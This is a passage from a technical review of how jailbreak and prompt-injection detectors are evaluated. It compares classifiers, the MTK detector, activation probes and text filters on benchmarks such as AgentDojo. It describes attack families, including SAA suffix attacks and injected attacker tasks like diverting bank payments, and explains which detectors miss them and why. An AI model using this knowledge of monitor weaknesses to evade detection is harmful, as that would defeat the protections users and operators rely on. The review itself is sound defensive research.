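Training on the 24 examples also led the classifier to treat encoded text as an attack, because the training data contained no harmless encoded prompts. In a separate test with unfamiliar encodings, the examples raised detection of obfuscated attacks from 23.3% to 96.0%, but the share of harmless encoded prompts that the classifier labelled correctly fell from 92.0% to 9.3%.

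Akhi also tested three ready-made classifiers, two from ProtectAI and one from deepset. All three are built on the same version of DeBERTa, so they differ mainly in their training data. The second test set is deepset's public one, which has 60 injections written by people and 56 legitimate prompts. None of the classifiers flagged a legitimate prompt, so the table gives only the share of injections caught.

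| Classifier | Accuracy on Akhi's test with withheld types | Injections caught in deepset's test |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 93.6% | 36.7% |
| ProtectAI, version 1 | 78.9% | 41.7% |
| Akhi's classifier | 75.5% | 22.2% |
| deepset | 73.0% | 98.3% |

The deepset classifier was trained on the training half of deepset's own dataset. It comes first by a wide margin on deepset's test but last on Akhi's, where it caught every attack but also flagged 332 of the 418 benign prompts.

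Withholding attack types doesn't always lower the score. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, fine-tuned a similar model, BERT, and reported an AUROC of 0.997 on random splits. When they withheld one of five jailbreak types, such as role-play or appeals to ethics, the AUROC was still between 0.99 and 1.00.

This may mean that the five types have a lot in common, but the test was easier than it sounds. All the prompts came from the same two collections, so the withheld jailbreaks could share wording with those in training. Another classifier, which was just over 80% accurate, assigned most of the type labels, so some jailbreaks of the withheld type probably stayed in the training data.

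### The same test with and without its sources in training

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, compared lightweight classifiers with neural networks on jailbreaks from nine sources. One of the lightweight classifiers, LightGBM, builds decision trees from the frequencies of words and short strings of characters. The researchers trained some classifiers on four of the sources and tested them on the other five. They also trained classifiers on a random mixture of all nine and ran the same test. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged prompts that are attacks.

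| Classifier | Trained on the four other sources | Trained on all nine sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.795 | 0.997 |
| DeBERTa | 0.645 | 0.969 |
| LightGBM | 0.412 | 0.991 |

The figures exaggerate the benefit of training on the test sources. Both splits draw on the same pool, so about 70% of the test prompts were probably also in the mixed training data. The scores in the right-hand column are also less impressive than they look, because 97% of the test prompts are attacks and flagging every prompt would score 0.985. Still, training on the test sources changes each classifier's score by more than the choice between Gemma and DeBERTa does in either column.

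Unequal access probably also affects two of the paper's main conclusions. Mamba, a small network, scored 0.981 on this test, far above the other classifiers' scores in the left-hand column. Majhi and colleagues attribute this to a better grasp of what attackers intend. But the same trained version of Mamba also produced their results on the nine-source mixture, so it had probably trained on all nine sources. If so, the fair comparison is with the right-hand column, where both Gemma and LightGBM score higher than Mamba.

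The other conclusion is that lightweight classifiers handle obfuscated jailbreaks much better than Gemma. LightGBM scores 0.948 and Gemma 0.687. In an appendix, however, LightGBM scores only 0.346 on obfuscated jailbreaks, most likely because it had trained on obfuscated prompts in the main comparison but not in the appendix. If Gemma had not trained on them either, it would be far ahead when neither model had access to such examples, at 0.687 to 0.346.

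### Equal data and different tests

Rankings can also change when every method has the same training data. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained detectors on 694 prompts from three datasets. They tested them on held-out prompts from those datasets and on three collections from other sources, using F1 averaged over the attack and benign classes. The first collection pairs harmful requests with ordinary instructions. The second pairs injections with harmless prompts that contain suspicious words such as "ignore". The third, Qualifire, is a more conventional injection benchmark.

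| Detector | Same datasets | Harmful requests | Suspicious but harmless words | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.595 | 0.496 | 0.808 | 0.673 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.830 | 0.717 | 0.615 | 0.715 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.748 | 0.636 | 0.643 |
| DeBERTa | 0.935 | 0.753 | 0.731 | 0.637 |

A different detector comes first in each column, although RoBERTa and DeBERTa are too close to separate in the first two. Testing only on the training datasets would have ranked the word-frequency detector last by a wide margin, but it does best on the test meant to fool detectors that rely on suspicious words. The ranking on that test also depends on the measure. At a false-positive rate of 1%, DeBERTa caught an average of 35% of the attacks and the word-frequency detector caught 23%, although DeBERTa's results varied widely between runs.

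### Guardrails with undisclosed training data

Akinrele and Gowda also tested LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner that uses the second ProtectAI classifier. It scored 0.724 on Qualifire, close to the best of their own detectors, but only 0.454 on the test with suspicious but harmless words. Its training data may have resembled Qualifire more closely, but they didn't retrain it on their 694 prompts, so we can't tell from the scores whether its data or its design made the difference. Akhi suggests that this classifier did well on obfuscated attacks because its training data covered more types of attack. That explanation fits the scores, but Akhi inferred it from them.

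When a vendor keeps both the model and the training data private, outsiders can't test whether a product's scores come from its method or its training data. They can't retrain the product without a given dataset or train a rival on the same examples. They often can't tell whether a public test set was in the training data either, so a high score on a well-known benchmark may mean that the product detects attacks well or that its developers trained it on that benchmark.

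Low scores are just as hard to explain. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested commercial supervision systems, which screen what people send to a language model. The products detected some known jailbreak patterns but sometimes missed nearly all harmful questions that were asked directly. Asking a general-purpose language model whether a question was harmful worked much better by the paper's overall score.

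The products may have done worse because of their design, or because their developers trained them mainly on disguised attacks and included few direct questions. The general-purpose models were trained on undisclosed data, which may have included published jailbreaks. A buyer can still use the scores to choose between the systems as sold, but they don't show that general-purpose models are a better method of detection.

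## Jailbreak detectors whose results depend on a reference set

Some open jailbreak detectors compare each new prompt with a reference set of stored prompts. A researcher can easily replace some of those prompts without changing the method and see how the results change, which outsiders can't do with the training data of a closed product. Tehabsim and colleagues did this with a recent detector called Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK). On one language model, replacing an eighth of MTK's reference set raised its detection rate for one family of attacks from 0.2% to 100%.

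### How MTK works

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which produces new activations. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) expected a benign prompt to stay close to other benign prompts at every layer, and a jailbreak to lie near harmful requests at some layers and near benign prompts at others.

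MTK's reference set has 800 benign and 800 harmful prompts. The benign prompts are 300 each from Dolly and Alpaca, two collections of ordinary instructions, and 200 from OR-Bench, whose prompts sound dangerous but are harmless. The harmful prompts are 600 from PKU-SafeRLHF and 100 each from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

MTK scores a new prompt in three steps:

1. At each layer, it takes the activations at the prompt's last token and measures how far they are from those of all 1,600 stored prompts.
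2. It sorts the stored prompts from nearest to farthest and averages the positions of the $k$ nearest benign ones, with $k=10$.
3. It passes the list of averages, one per layer, to an isolation forest, which scores how unusual the list is.

Tehabsim and colleagues give a formula for this average. For prompt $p$ at layer $\ell$, it amounts to

$$r_\ell(p) = \frac{(1+m_1) + (2+m_2) + \dots + (k+m_k)}{k},$$

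where $m_j$ is the number of harmful references that are closer to the prompt than its $j$-th nearest benign reference. For example, suppose $k$ is 3 and the nearest references are, in order, benign, harmful, benign, harmful, harmful and benign. The benign ones are in positions 1, 3 and 6, with an average of 3.33. In the formula, $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ are 0, 1 and 3, which gives the same positions, $1+0$, $2+1$ and $3+3$.

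An isolation forest is a large set of decision trees that split the data at random points. Unusual items can usually be separated from the rest in a few splits, so items that need fewer splits get higher anomaly scores. MTK's forest trains only on the lists from benign prompts, so it flags any list that differs from the benign ones, whether the prompt is closer to the harmful references than usual or farther from them.

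### What the stored harmful prompts contribute

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on four language models against ten jailbreak attacks and compared it with seven other detectors. MTK had the highest AUROC in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack, and averaged 0.940. The next best detector overall was SelfDefend, which asks GPT-3.5 to judge the prompt and averaged 0.847. On Llama-2, MTK caught 95% of prompts from the GCG attack while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of OR-Bench prompts. When Zhang and colleagues optimised attacks on Llama-2 to evade MTK, it caught 85% of them on average.

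The MTK paper describes its method as needing no jailbreak training data, and it leaves out a detector called JBShield because JBShield needs jailbreak prompts for calibration. But the method's official code, *MTK* by the GitHub user Rookie143, lists harmful prompts under "Training Datasets", and these still count as attack data. *Alert* (2026) uses the term "zero-shot jailbreak detection" for a similar setting, in which a detector trains on benign and harmful prompts but not on the templates that turn harmful prompts into jailbreaks.

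MTK couldn't work without harmful prompts in its reference set. If there were none, every $m_j$ in the formula would be zero, and every prompt would score 5.5 at every layer. The isolation forest trains only on benign prompts, but the numbers it trains on come from comparing those prompts with harmful ones.

Some of the harmful references also share a source with the test attacks. Zhang and colleagues state that their reference and test prompts come from different datasets, but they made the test attacks from AdvBench requests and took 100 of the references from AdvBench. Some attacks may therefore be disguised versions of requests that MTK had stored.

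MTK stores OR-Bench prompts as benign references. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues added OR-Bench prompts, labelled benign, to the training data of the seven rival detectors. All seven then flagged fewer harmless OR-Bench prompts, but six also caught fewer attacks. MTK's good result on harmless OR-Bench prompts therefore doesn't seem to come from the OR-Bench references alone. Zhang and colleagues describe no similar control for the 800 harmful prompts.

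In the MTK paper's own tests on Llama-2, the detector's results depended on which references it used and how many. With harmful references from PKU-SafeRLHF, MTK had an AUROC of 0.929 when the benign references came from Dolly and 0.818 when they came from UltraChat, a set of conversations. With 200 references of each type instead of 800, its average AUROC on three attacks fell from 0.938 to 0.838. These differences are slightly larger than MTK's lead of 0.092 over SelfDefend on the same model. The default of 800 also did better than 1,200 or 1,600, so it may have been chosen using results on the test attacks.

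### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues ran the September 2026 release of MTK on the same four models: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. They used the twelve attack families in the release, which are the ten attacks from the paper with one of them in three versions. They also tested three other detectors that use a model's internal signals:

- GradSafe pairs the prompt with a compliant reply such as "Sure", computes the gradient of the model's error on that reply, and compares it with stored gradients from unsafe prompts.
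- HiddenDetect measures how closely the prompt's activations match a direction associated with refusals.
- The third is a linear probe trained on MTK's reference set.

A fifth detector, windowed perplexity, looks only at the text. It flags prompts with passages that a language model finds very improbable.

They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of Dolly prompts, then ran the detector on benign prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the benign prompts in ToxicChat, one collection of such conversations, depending on the model. On WildChat, another collection, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5%.

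For MTK and the probe, part of the problem is that Dolly also supplied benign references. New Dolly prompts resemble the stored ones and get low scores, so a threshold set on them is too low for other prompts. Windowed perplexity has no references and still flagged 12.2% to 17.4% of ToxicChat prompts, so the references can't be the whole explanation. MTK raised fewer false alarms when Tehabsim and colleagues set its threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat than it did with the Dolly threshold, so the small number of calibration prompts (200) doesn't explain its excess false alarms either.

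Setting the threshold on real prompts brought false alarms closer to 5% but lowered detection. On Llama-2, MTK caught 92.9% of GCG prompts with the Dolly threshold, close to the 95% that Zhang and colleagues reported, but only 42.9% with the ToxicChat threshold, although there were just 42 GCG prompts. Averaged over all twelve attack families, the probe's detection rate on Llama-2 fell from 95.4% to 70.5%, and GradSafe's on Mistral fell from 75.4% to 35.0%. A comparison between a detector calibrated on Dolly and one calibrated on ToxicChat would therefore be badly skewed, even if both had the same attack data.

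In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case when they extended GradSafe to whole conversations. The extended detector separated human-written jailbreaks from benign conversations with an AUROC of 0.98 when a language model had generated the benign conversations, and 0.76 when they came from WildChat. A threshold set on the generated conversations flagged more than 90% of the benign WildChat conversations.

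Length probably accounts for some of this. The generated conversations mostly had two turns, while the WildChat sample matched the longer jailbreaks in length. The detector uses the highest score from any part of a conversation, so a longer conversation has more chances to exceed the threshold.

### Replacing 200 harmful references

With thresholds set on real prompts, MTK missed most attacks in some families. The clearest case was SAA, a suffix attack. MTK caught 0.2% of SAA attacks on Llama-3. To test whether the suffix was responsible, Tehabsim and colleagues attached SAA suffixes to 850 different harmful requests. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.7% of these, compared with 96.9% of the same requests without the suffix. On Llama-2, the figures were 11.2% and 93.5%. The plain harmful prompts in the reference set helped MTK detect the requests on their own, but rarely with an SAA suffix attached.

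Their main experiment added information about the disguise by replacing 200 of the 600 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with SAA-like prompts, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with other PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. Each time they refitted the isolation forest and reset the threshold to a 5% budget, so the method stayed the same. The table gives detection rates in percent, averaged over three reference sets, first for SAA and then for the other eleven families.

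| Harmful references | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 / 61.0 | 0.2 / 78.5 | 43.8 / 47.2 | 1.1 / 56.3 |
| 200 ordinary replacements | 0.0 / 55.5 | 0.2 / 78.9 | 35.7 / 41.7 | 0.9 / 55.9 |
| 200 SAA-like replacements | 70.6 / 56.4 | 100.0 / 72.7 | 32.4 / 9.5 | 100.0 / 49.2 |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, MTK missed almost all SAA prompts with its original references but caught every one with the SAA-like references. The ordinary replacements made almost no difference. If someone had published the version with SAA-like references as a new detector, a comparison with the original would have shown a gain of 99.8 points on Llama-3, all of it from attack data.

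The jump is so large partly because the SAA prompts are similar to one another. They all contain the same underlying request, so their scores cluster and a small shift can move the whole family over the threshold. On Llama-2 with the original references, for instance, loosening the threshold so that false alarms rose from 5.4% to 7.6% raised SAA detection from 11.4% to 100%. The experiment shows that the choice of references can determine whether MTK catches a family of attacks, but detection of a more varied family might change less sharply.

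Compared with the ordinary replacements, detection of the other families fell by about 6 points on Llama-3 and 7 on Vicuna, and hardly changed on Llama-2. An average over all twelve families would hide most of this, since on Llama-3 the average is 72.3% with the ordinary replacements and 75.0% with the SAA-like ones.

On Mistral, SAA detection was slightly lower with the SAA-like references than with the ordinary replacements, and detection of the other families fell from 41.7% to 9.5%. A shuffled variant and a randomised variant of the SAA-like references reduced detection of the other families by a similar amount, and the randomised one also reduced SAA detection on Mistral to zero.

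The cause of the losses on Mistral isn't clear, but MTK's design makes them possible. The isolation forest flags departures from the benign pattern in either direction. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts have fewer harmful references ahead of their nearest benign ones than benign prompts do, while on Mistral they have more. New references also change the lists for benign prompts, and therefore the forest and the threshold, so adding examples of an attack doesn't necessarily make MTK more sensitive to it.

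Even a few odd references can affect the scores. Three entries in the Llama-2 reference set were formatting errors from PKU-SafeRLHF, and they often ranked close to SAA prompts. Across 50 random reference sets, the AUROC for SAA tended to rise with the number of these errors (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing the errors with ordinary harmful prompts lowered that AUROC, while replacing ordinary references had a much smaller effect. MTK was ranking SAA prompts partly by their resemblance to broken text. The errors contributed little to its low detection rate at the 5% budget.

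### Random draws and the released seeds

MTK picks its references at random from larger collections, and a number called the seed determines the draw. Tehabsim and colleagues ran the released code with 50 seeds for each model. The average AUROC changed little, but SAA detection on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3%. Because the seed also determines which attack prompts are in the test and how the isolation forest makes its splits, they then fixed both and redrew only the references. SAA detection on Mistral still ranged from 0% to 100%.

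That is an extreme case. The differences between reference sets were sometimes no larger than the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of prompts, so the draw isn't always the main source of variation. But with every draw, MTK caught fewer than 20% of the attacks in at least one family of 50 or more prompts.

The release includes one seed for each model. By average AUROC, the released seed ranked second of 50 for Llama-2 and first for Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. Seeds picked without regard to their results would be very unlikely to rank so high on all four models. Tehabsim and colleagues don't infer why these seeds were chosen. If someone chose them for their AUROC, the test attacks served as tuning data, even though the reference set contained no jailbreaks. The effect on average AUROC would be small, but detection of a single attack family could change completely, so results from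 several draws are more informative than results from one.

### A linear probe trained on the same prompts

The probe is a matched-data baseline for MTK. It is a logistic regression trained on activations from the same 800 benign and 800 harmful prompts. The table gives the average detection rate over the twelve families, in percent, with thresholds set on real prompts.

| Model | MTK, 1% budget | Probe, 1% budget | MTK, 5% budget | Probe, 5% budget |
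|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 12.5 | 36.3 | 57.0 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3 | 17.4 | 41.6 | 74.2 | 68.3 |
| Mistral | 16.0 | 28.6 | 60.8 | 50.6 |
| Vicuna | 36.9 | 18.8 | 55.4 | 40.3 |

The probe catches more attacks than MTK on three of the four models at the 1% false-alarm budget, but MTK catches more on three of the four at the 5% budget. MTK also has the higher average AUROC on three of the four. With equal data, the better method depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept.

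The actual false-positive rates differ slightly from the budgets, which affects some of the gaps. On Vicuna at the 1% budget, MTK flagged 2.0% of benign prompts and the probe 1.2%, so MTK's lead there comes partly from a looser threshold. The same applies on Mistral at the 5% budget, where MTK flagged 4.8% and the probe 2.8%. On Llama-3, the two rates were close at both budgets, and the probe still leads at 1% and MTK at 5%.

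Tehabsim and colleagues label their full table "Not a ranking of detectors". They had to adapt GradSafe to three of the models and used an adapted version of HiddenDetect, so these detectors' low scores may be due to the adaptations. MTK and the probe don't have this problem, but the table covers only one reference set per model, drawn with the released seeds, and other draws might change which of them scores higher.

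Zhang and colleagues did not compare MTK with a probe trained on MTK's references. The closest rival they tested was HSF, a small classifier that uses activations from the last layer. HSF averaged an AUROC of 0.720 on Llama-2, while Tehabsim and colleagues' probe averaged 0.950 on nearly the same attacks. MTK scored about the same in both papers (0.940 and 0.935), so an easier test probably doesn't explain the probe's higher score. HSF may have done worse because of its layer or its training data. Either way, MTK's large lead over HSF is weak evidence of an advantage over a well-built probe.

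Neither method solved the SAA problem. At the 5% budget, the probe caught at most 0.2% of SAA prompts on every model except Mistral, where it caught 46.6%. Windowed perplexity, which uses no attack data, caught all of them on three models and 25.2% on Vicuna at the 1% budget, but it did poorly on most other attack families. A developer worried about SAA could therefore add a perplexity check instead of SAA-like references.

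Qiu and Li (2026) also compared stored examples with a plain classifier in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*. They trained a text encoder to separate harmful from benign prompts. Their detector, JDPI, groups labelled prompts into clusters, stores the centre of each cluster, and checks whether a new prompt is closer to a harmful centre or a benign one. On four benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.173 to 0.310 higher than that of Llama Guard 3, a ready-made guardrail that Qiu and Li hadn't trained on those benchmarks.

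A plain classifier using the same encoder came within 0.017 of JDPI on all four benchmarks, so the stored centres explain little of JDPI's lead over Llama Guard. Most of that lead probably comes from training on each benchmark's own data, although the encoder also differs. The classifier had three to four times as many labelled examples as JDPI, so the comparison between them isn't exact. JDPI did nearly as well with fewer labels, and it was 1.59 points more accurate on average when Qiu and Li trained both on one benchmark and tested them on another.

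A different method can also help when the data stay the same. *Before the Last Token* trained probes on plainly worded harmful prompts, using only the activations at the last token. The probes caught most plain requests but missed many jailbreaks. A second model, trained on the same prompts, tracked how activations changed from token to token and caught many of the jailbreaks the probes had missed. Signs of harmful intent often appeared earlier in the prompt, and the probe could no longer detect them at the last token. Taking the highest probe score across all tokens also picked up those signs but flagged far too many safe prompts.

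## Prompt-injection probes with the training data and the classifier varied separately

Tehabsim and colleagues changed MTK's data but not its method. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, changed both the classifier and the training data in probes that detect indirect prompt injections. They made the changes one after the other, so they could measure how much each contributed.

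The probes monitor agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as an email search or a file reader, and look for injections in the text that the tools return. A probe can screen every tool output with little extra compute because it reuses activations that the model computes anyway. It sends whatever it flags to a slower second check, often another language model, so a false alarm triggers one more check but doesn't block anything by itself.

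The data come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates four applications: banking, an office workspace, Slack and travel booking. Each application has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and attacker tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. Kale and Vishwanath ran six open models on every pair of user task and attacker task, about 23,000 runs per model. They inserted the attacker tasks with six templates. Some templates add only a short prefix such as "TODO:", while others wrap the task in a formatted message written as if it came from the user.

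### The standard probe

Kale and Vishwanath started from the pipeline in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each example is a point just before the agent acts, which Kale and Vishwanath call a moment. A moment is positive if the latest tool output contains injected text, whether or not the agent obeys it, and negative otherwise. The pipeline reads the model's activations just before the reply begins and trains a linear probe on them at each layer.

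Dong and colleagues trained on eight combinations of application, attack template and system prompt, and tested on 16 others in which all three were new. The best layer had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979 on each of eight models. They chose the best layer by its test score because they wanted to know how strong the signal could be. Selecting the layer this way matters more for some models than for others. In a related experiment, the best layer of Qwen3-8B scored 0.976 and the average layer 0.948, but for Qwen3.5-9B the figures were 0.926 and 0.718. Kale and Vishwanath chose their layers using held-out training data instead.

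They were more concerned about the negatives, which all come from attacked runs, either before the injection arrives or after the agent has moved on to another tool output. So positives and negatives also differ in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read. For example, the first moment of a run is always negative, because the agent hasn't called a tool yet.

### A baseline without the model

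To test how well such cues work on their own, Kale and Vishwanath fitted a logistic regression to seven numbers. Four describe the position in the conversation: the step number, the number of messages so far, the number of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the length of the prompt, the length of the latest tool output, and the total amount of text the tools have returned. The baseline uses neither activations nor the content of the text.

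On the standard test, its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The standard probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. The four position numbers alone gave 0.80 to 0.86, and the lengths added the rest, because an injection makes a tool output longer.

This means that a high score on the test is weak evidence that a probe detects injections. It doesn't prove that the probes rely on position and length, just as Fomin's dataset classifier didn't prove that attack probes relied on the dataset.

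Dong and colleagues had used the gap between a probe's AUROC on its training data and on the test as a rough measure of shortcut use, and found that the gap narrowed as the training set grew. This measure detects only shortcuts that stop working on the test. Kale and Vishwanath point out that held-out data can't expose a shortcut, such as position, that is present in both training and test data.

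Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, had found a similar problem in a single web agent that reads screenshots. Their probe separated pages with a malicious banner from clean pages with an AUROC of 0.998. They replaced the banner's text with gibberish, keeping its size, position, font and colour. The same probe separated these pages from clean ones equally well, but it couldn't tell the malicious banners from the gibberish (AUROC 0.489, 95% interval 0.327 to 0.647).

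The probe tended to rank malicious banners above banners with a harmless instruction (AUROC 0.718), so it may have responded partly to the banners' meaning. The test is too small to confirm this, with 20 runs and only five different harmless instructions.

Li and colleagues also tried a baseline of four numbers on injections hidden in a page's text or in tool outputs. It scored a perfect 1.000, while the probe scored 0.705 and 0.771. The perfect score was guaranteed because one of the numbers was how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, which is zero for every clean prompt and positive for every injected one. A monitor in real use has no clean version to compare with. The later baseline avoids this problem because a monitor could compute all seven of its numbers from the conversation.

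### Clean twins and look-alikes

Kale and Vishwanath then held the conversation fixed. They built their test cases from only one of the templates that wrap the attacker task in a message, which they call the formatted template. For each attack that used it, they tested four variants at the same moment of the same task:

- The clean twin comes from a run of the same task without an injection.
- The harmless look-alike keeps the formatted message but replaces the attacker's request with a harmless notice, for example that a meeting has moved.
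- The harmless instruction is a plain sentence meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.
- The plain-text attack is the attacker's request without the formatting.

A good probe flags the real attack and the plain-text attack but not the other three. Kale and Vishwanath checked how closely the twins matched by replaying some of the clean runs with the injection inserted. In 85% to 89% of pairs, the resulting prompt matched the attacked prompt token for token.

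Against clean twins, the seven-number baseline's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. The standard probe's median AUROC over the six models fell from 0.99 to 0.87 in applications it had trained on, so it detects part of the injection. But at its default threshold of 0.5, the probe flagged 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes.

### Changing the classifier and then the data

The new classifier is a regularised logistic regression, which penalises large weights. It is linear, like the standard probe, and differs from it only in how it fits its weights.

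The new data include matched negatives, benign examples that resemble an attack in every feature the probe should ignore. For each attack in the training runs that used the formatted template, Kale and Vishwanath added its clean twin and a look-alike. They also added every moment of the clean runs, and plain-text attacks as extra positives. The training and test look-alikes used different notices.

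The table gives median percentages over the six models. The applications were seen during training, but most of the user tasks were new. The false-alarm columns use the default threshold. The last column covers only attacks the agent fell for and uses a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications.

| Probe | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Successful attacks stopped |
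|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 80 | 98 | 90 | 79 |
| New classifier, standard data | 59 | 95 | 81 | 91 |
| New classifier, new data | 17 | 11 | 33 | 95 |

Whether the improvement comes mainly from the classifier or the training data depends on the measure. The share of clean twins flagged falls by 63 points, of which the classifier accounts for 21 and the data for 42. For look-alikes, the classifier accounts for 3 points of the fall and the data for 84. The share of successful attacks stopped rises by 16 points, of which the classifier accounts for 12 and the data for 4.

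The split between classifier and data is less certain for attacks stopped than for false alarms, because the three probes raise different numbers of false alarms at that threshold. If 1% of tool outputs carried attacks, the standard probe would send about 20,000 of every million outputs to the second check. The new classifier would send 45,000 with the standard data and 21,000 with the new data. Some of the classifier's 12 points may therefore come from a looser threshold, while the new data raised detection slightly and more than halved the number of second checks.

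At equal false-positive rates, with each threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, the standard probe catches a median of 55% of all attacks. The new classifier raises the median to 68.5%, and using the new data as well raises it to 95.5%. On this measure, the data account for two thirds of the gain.

Kale and Vishwanath didn't train the standard probe's classifier on the new data, so one of the four combinations is missing. The split between the classifier's contribution and the data's might have been different if they had changed the data first. The split also varies between models. On Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, changing the classifier raised the share of successful attacks stopped from 74% to 79%, and then changing the data raised it to 98%. Nemotron is the only one of the six models for which the 95% interval for the data's contribution excludes zero. The other five intervals include zero partly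 because each model had only 48 to 163 successful attacks in this test.

AgentDojo may also make detection in seen applications too easy. All the banking attacks use the same attacker's bank account, and the workspace and travel attacks use one email address per application. A probe could learn to recognise these details, and Kale and Vishwanath didn't test probes with new ones. In new applications, which share none of these details, the final probe still ranked attacks above their clean twins, with a median AUROC of 0.92.

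### What the added examples contributed

The new data increased the number of examples in the standard data by only about a tenth, and about three quarters of the additions were benign. Kale and Vishwanath tested the main additions separately, using the new classifier at a fixed layer. The table gives the median percentages flagged in seen applications. The first row differs slightly from the earlier table because of the layer.

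| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard data | 57 | 96 |
| With plain-text attacks | 64 | 96 |
| With clean moments from other positions | 45 | 94 |
| With clean twins | 22 | 89 |
| With look-alikes | 37 | 12 |
| With clean twins and look-alikes | 16 | 9 |
| With all additions | 17 | 11 |

The extra attacks didn't reduce false alarms. Clean twins helped much more than the same number of clean moments from other positions, and the look-alikes were needed to stop the probe from reacting to the formatting. Two detectors trained on the same attacks can therefore still have unequal data access if only one also trained on benign examples that match those attacks.

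These negatives are benign, but choosing them takes knowledge of the attacks. A developer has to know how attackers format their messages to write a look-alike, and a clean twin has to come from a moment when an attack would arrive. A detector trained on these negatives therefore has more information about the attacks than one trained on ordinary benign traffic.

The benefit also carries over only partly to other formats. When Kale and Vishwanath put the harmless notices into two of the other attack templates, training on the new data reduced the share flagged from 92% to 49% in seen applications. The final probe flagged 11% of the notices in the format used for training.

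*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found a sharper limit in text classifiers for prompt injection. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts with security-related language to the training data of a DeBERTa classifier. Its false-positive rate on a test set of similar, specially written prompts fell from 48.1% to 0.1%. On security-related prompts taken from public collections, the rate barely changed, from 31.4% to 31.0%. Varying the number of added prompts between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference to this second rate. Shire and Kim didn't try adding prompts from sources like those collections, which might have worked better.

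### A text filter trained on the same data

Kale and Vishwanath also trained a matched-data baseline that uses no activations. It counts words and pairs of words in the latest tool output and passes the counts to a logistic regression. They trained it separately on the standard data and the new data, so this comparison covers all four combinations of features and training data. The probe in the table of median percentages uses the new classifier.

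| Detector | Look-alikes flagged, seen applications | Successful attacks stopped, seen applications | Stopped in new applications, threshold from training applications | Stopped in new applications, threshold from the new application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter, standard data | 81 | 96 | 33 | 99 |
| Text filter, new data | 4 | 100 | 38 | 87 |
| Probe, standard data | 95 | 91 | 69 | 82 |
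| Probe, new data | 11 | 95 | 82 | 74 |

The new data reduced false alarms on look-alikes by 77 points for the text filter and 84 for the probe, so the benefit doesn't depend on reading activations. The text filter also learned cues other than formatting when trained on the standard data. It flagged 51% of clean twins, even though it has no access to position in the conversation. This may be because documents that contain an injection in the standard data rarely appear there without one, so their ordinary words also predict an attack. With the new data, the filter flagged 8% of clean twins.

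In seen applications, the text filter trained on the new data raised fewer false alarms than the probe and stopped more successful attacks. The probe caught 96% of plain-text attacks, compared with 85% for the filter. Word counts may work especially well on AgentDojo because its templates repeat the same phrases.

The probe's clearest advantage is that its threshold carries over to new applications. With thresholds set on the training applications, the probe stopped 82% of successful attacks in new applications, compared with 38% for the text filter. When the thresholds were set on the new application's normal traffic instead, the text filter stopped 87% and the probe stopped 74%. The text filter's scores still separated attacks from normal outputs in new applications, but its old threshold was too high. Setting a new threshold requires no attack examples, so the probe's advantage matters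 mainly to a developer who can't collect normal traffic before switching the monitor on.

### Weaker detection in new applications

For these tests, Kale and Vishwanath trained on two of the four applications and tested on the other two. The new data kept false alarms low, at 6% of clean twins and 10% of look-alikes at the default threshold. But the final probe flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probe. The threshold partly explains this gap, since the final probe was better at ranking those attacks above their clean twins (an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78).

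The classifier and the data also affect the share of attacks stopped differently here than in seen applications. With the threshold from the training applications, the standard probe stopped 80% of successful attacks, the new classifier stopped 69%, and the new classifier with the new data stopped 82%. The new classifier, which had seemed to explain most of the gain in seen applications, lowered detection by 11 percentage points, and the new data then raised it by 13.

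When the threshold was set on the new application's own traffic, the standard probe stopped 87% of successful attacks and the final probe stopped 74%, with a similar number of checks. Kale and Vishwanath explain that a threshold that flags only 1% of normal outputs is already above the scores of most clean twins, so the position shortcut causes few false alarms and removing it helps less.

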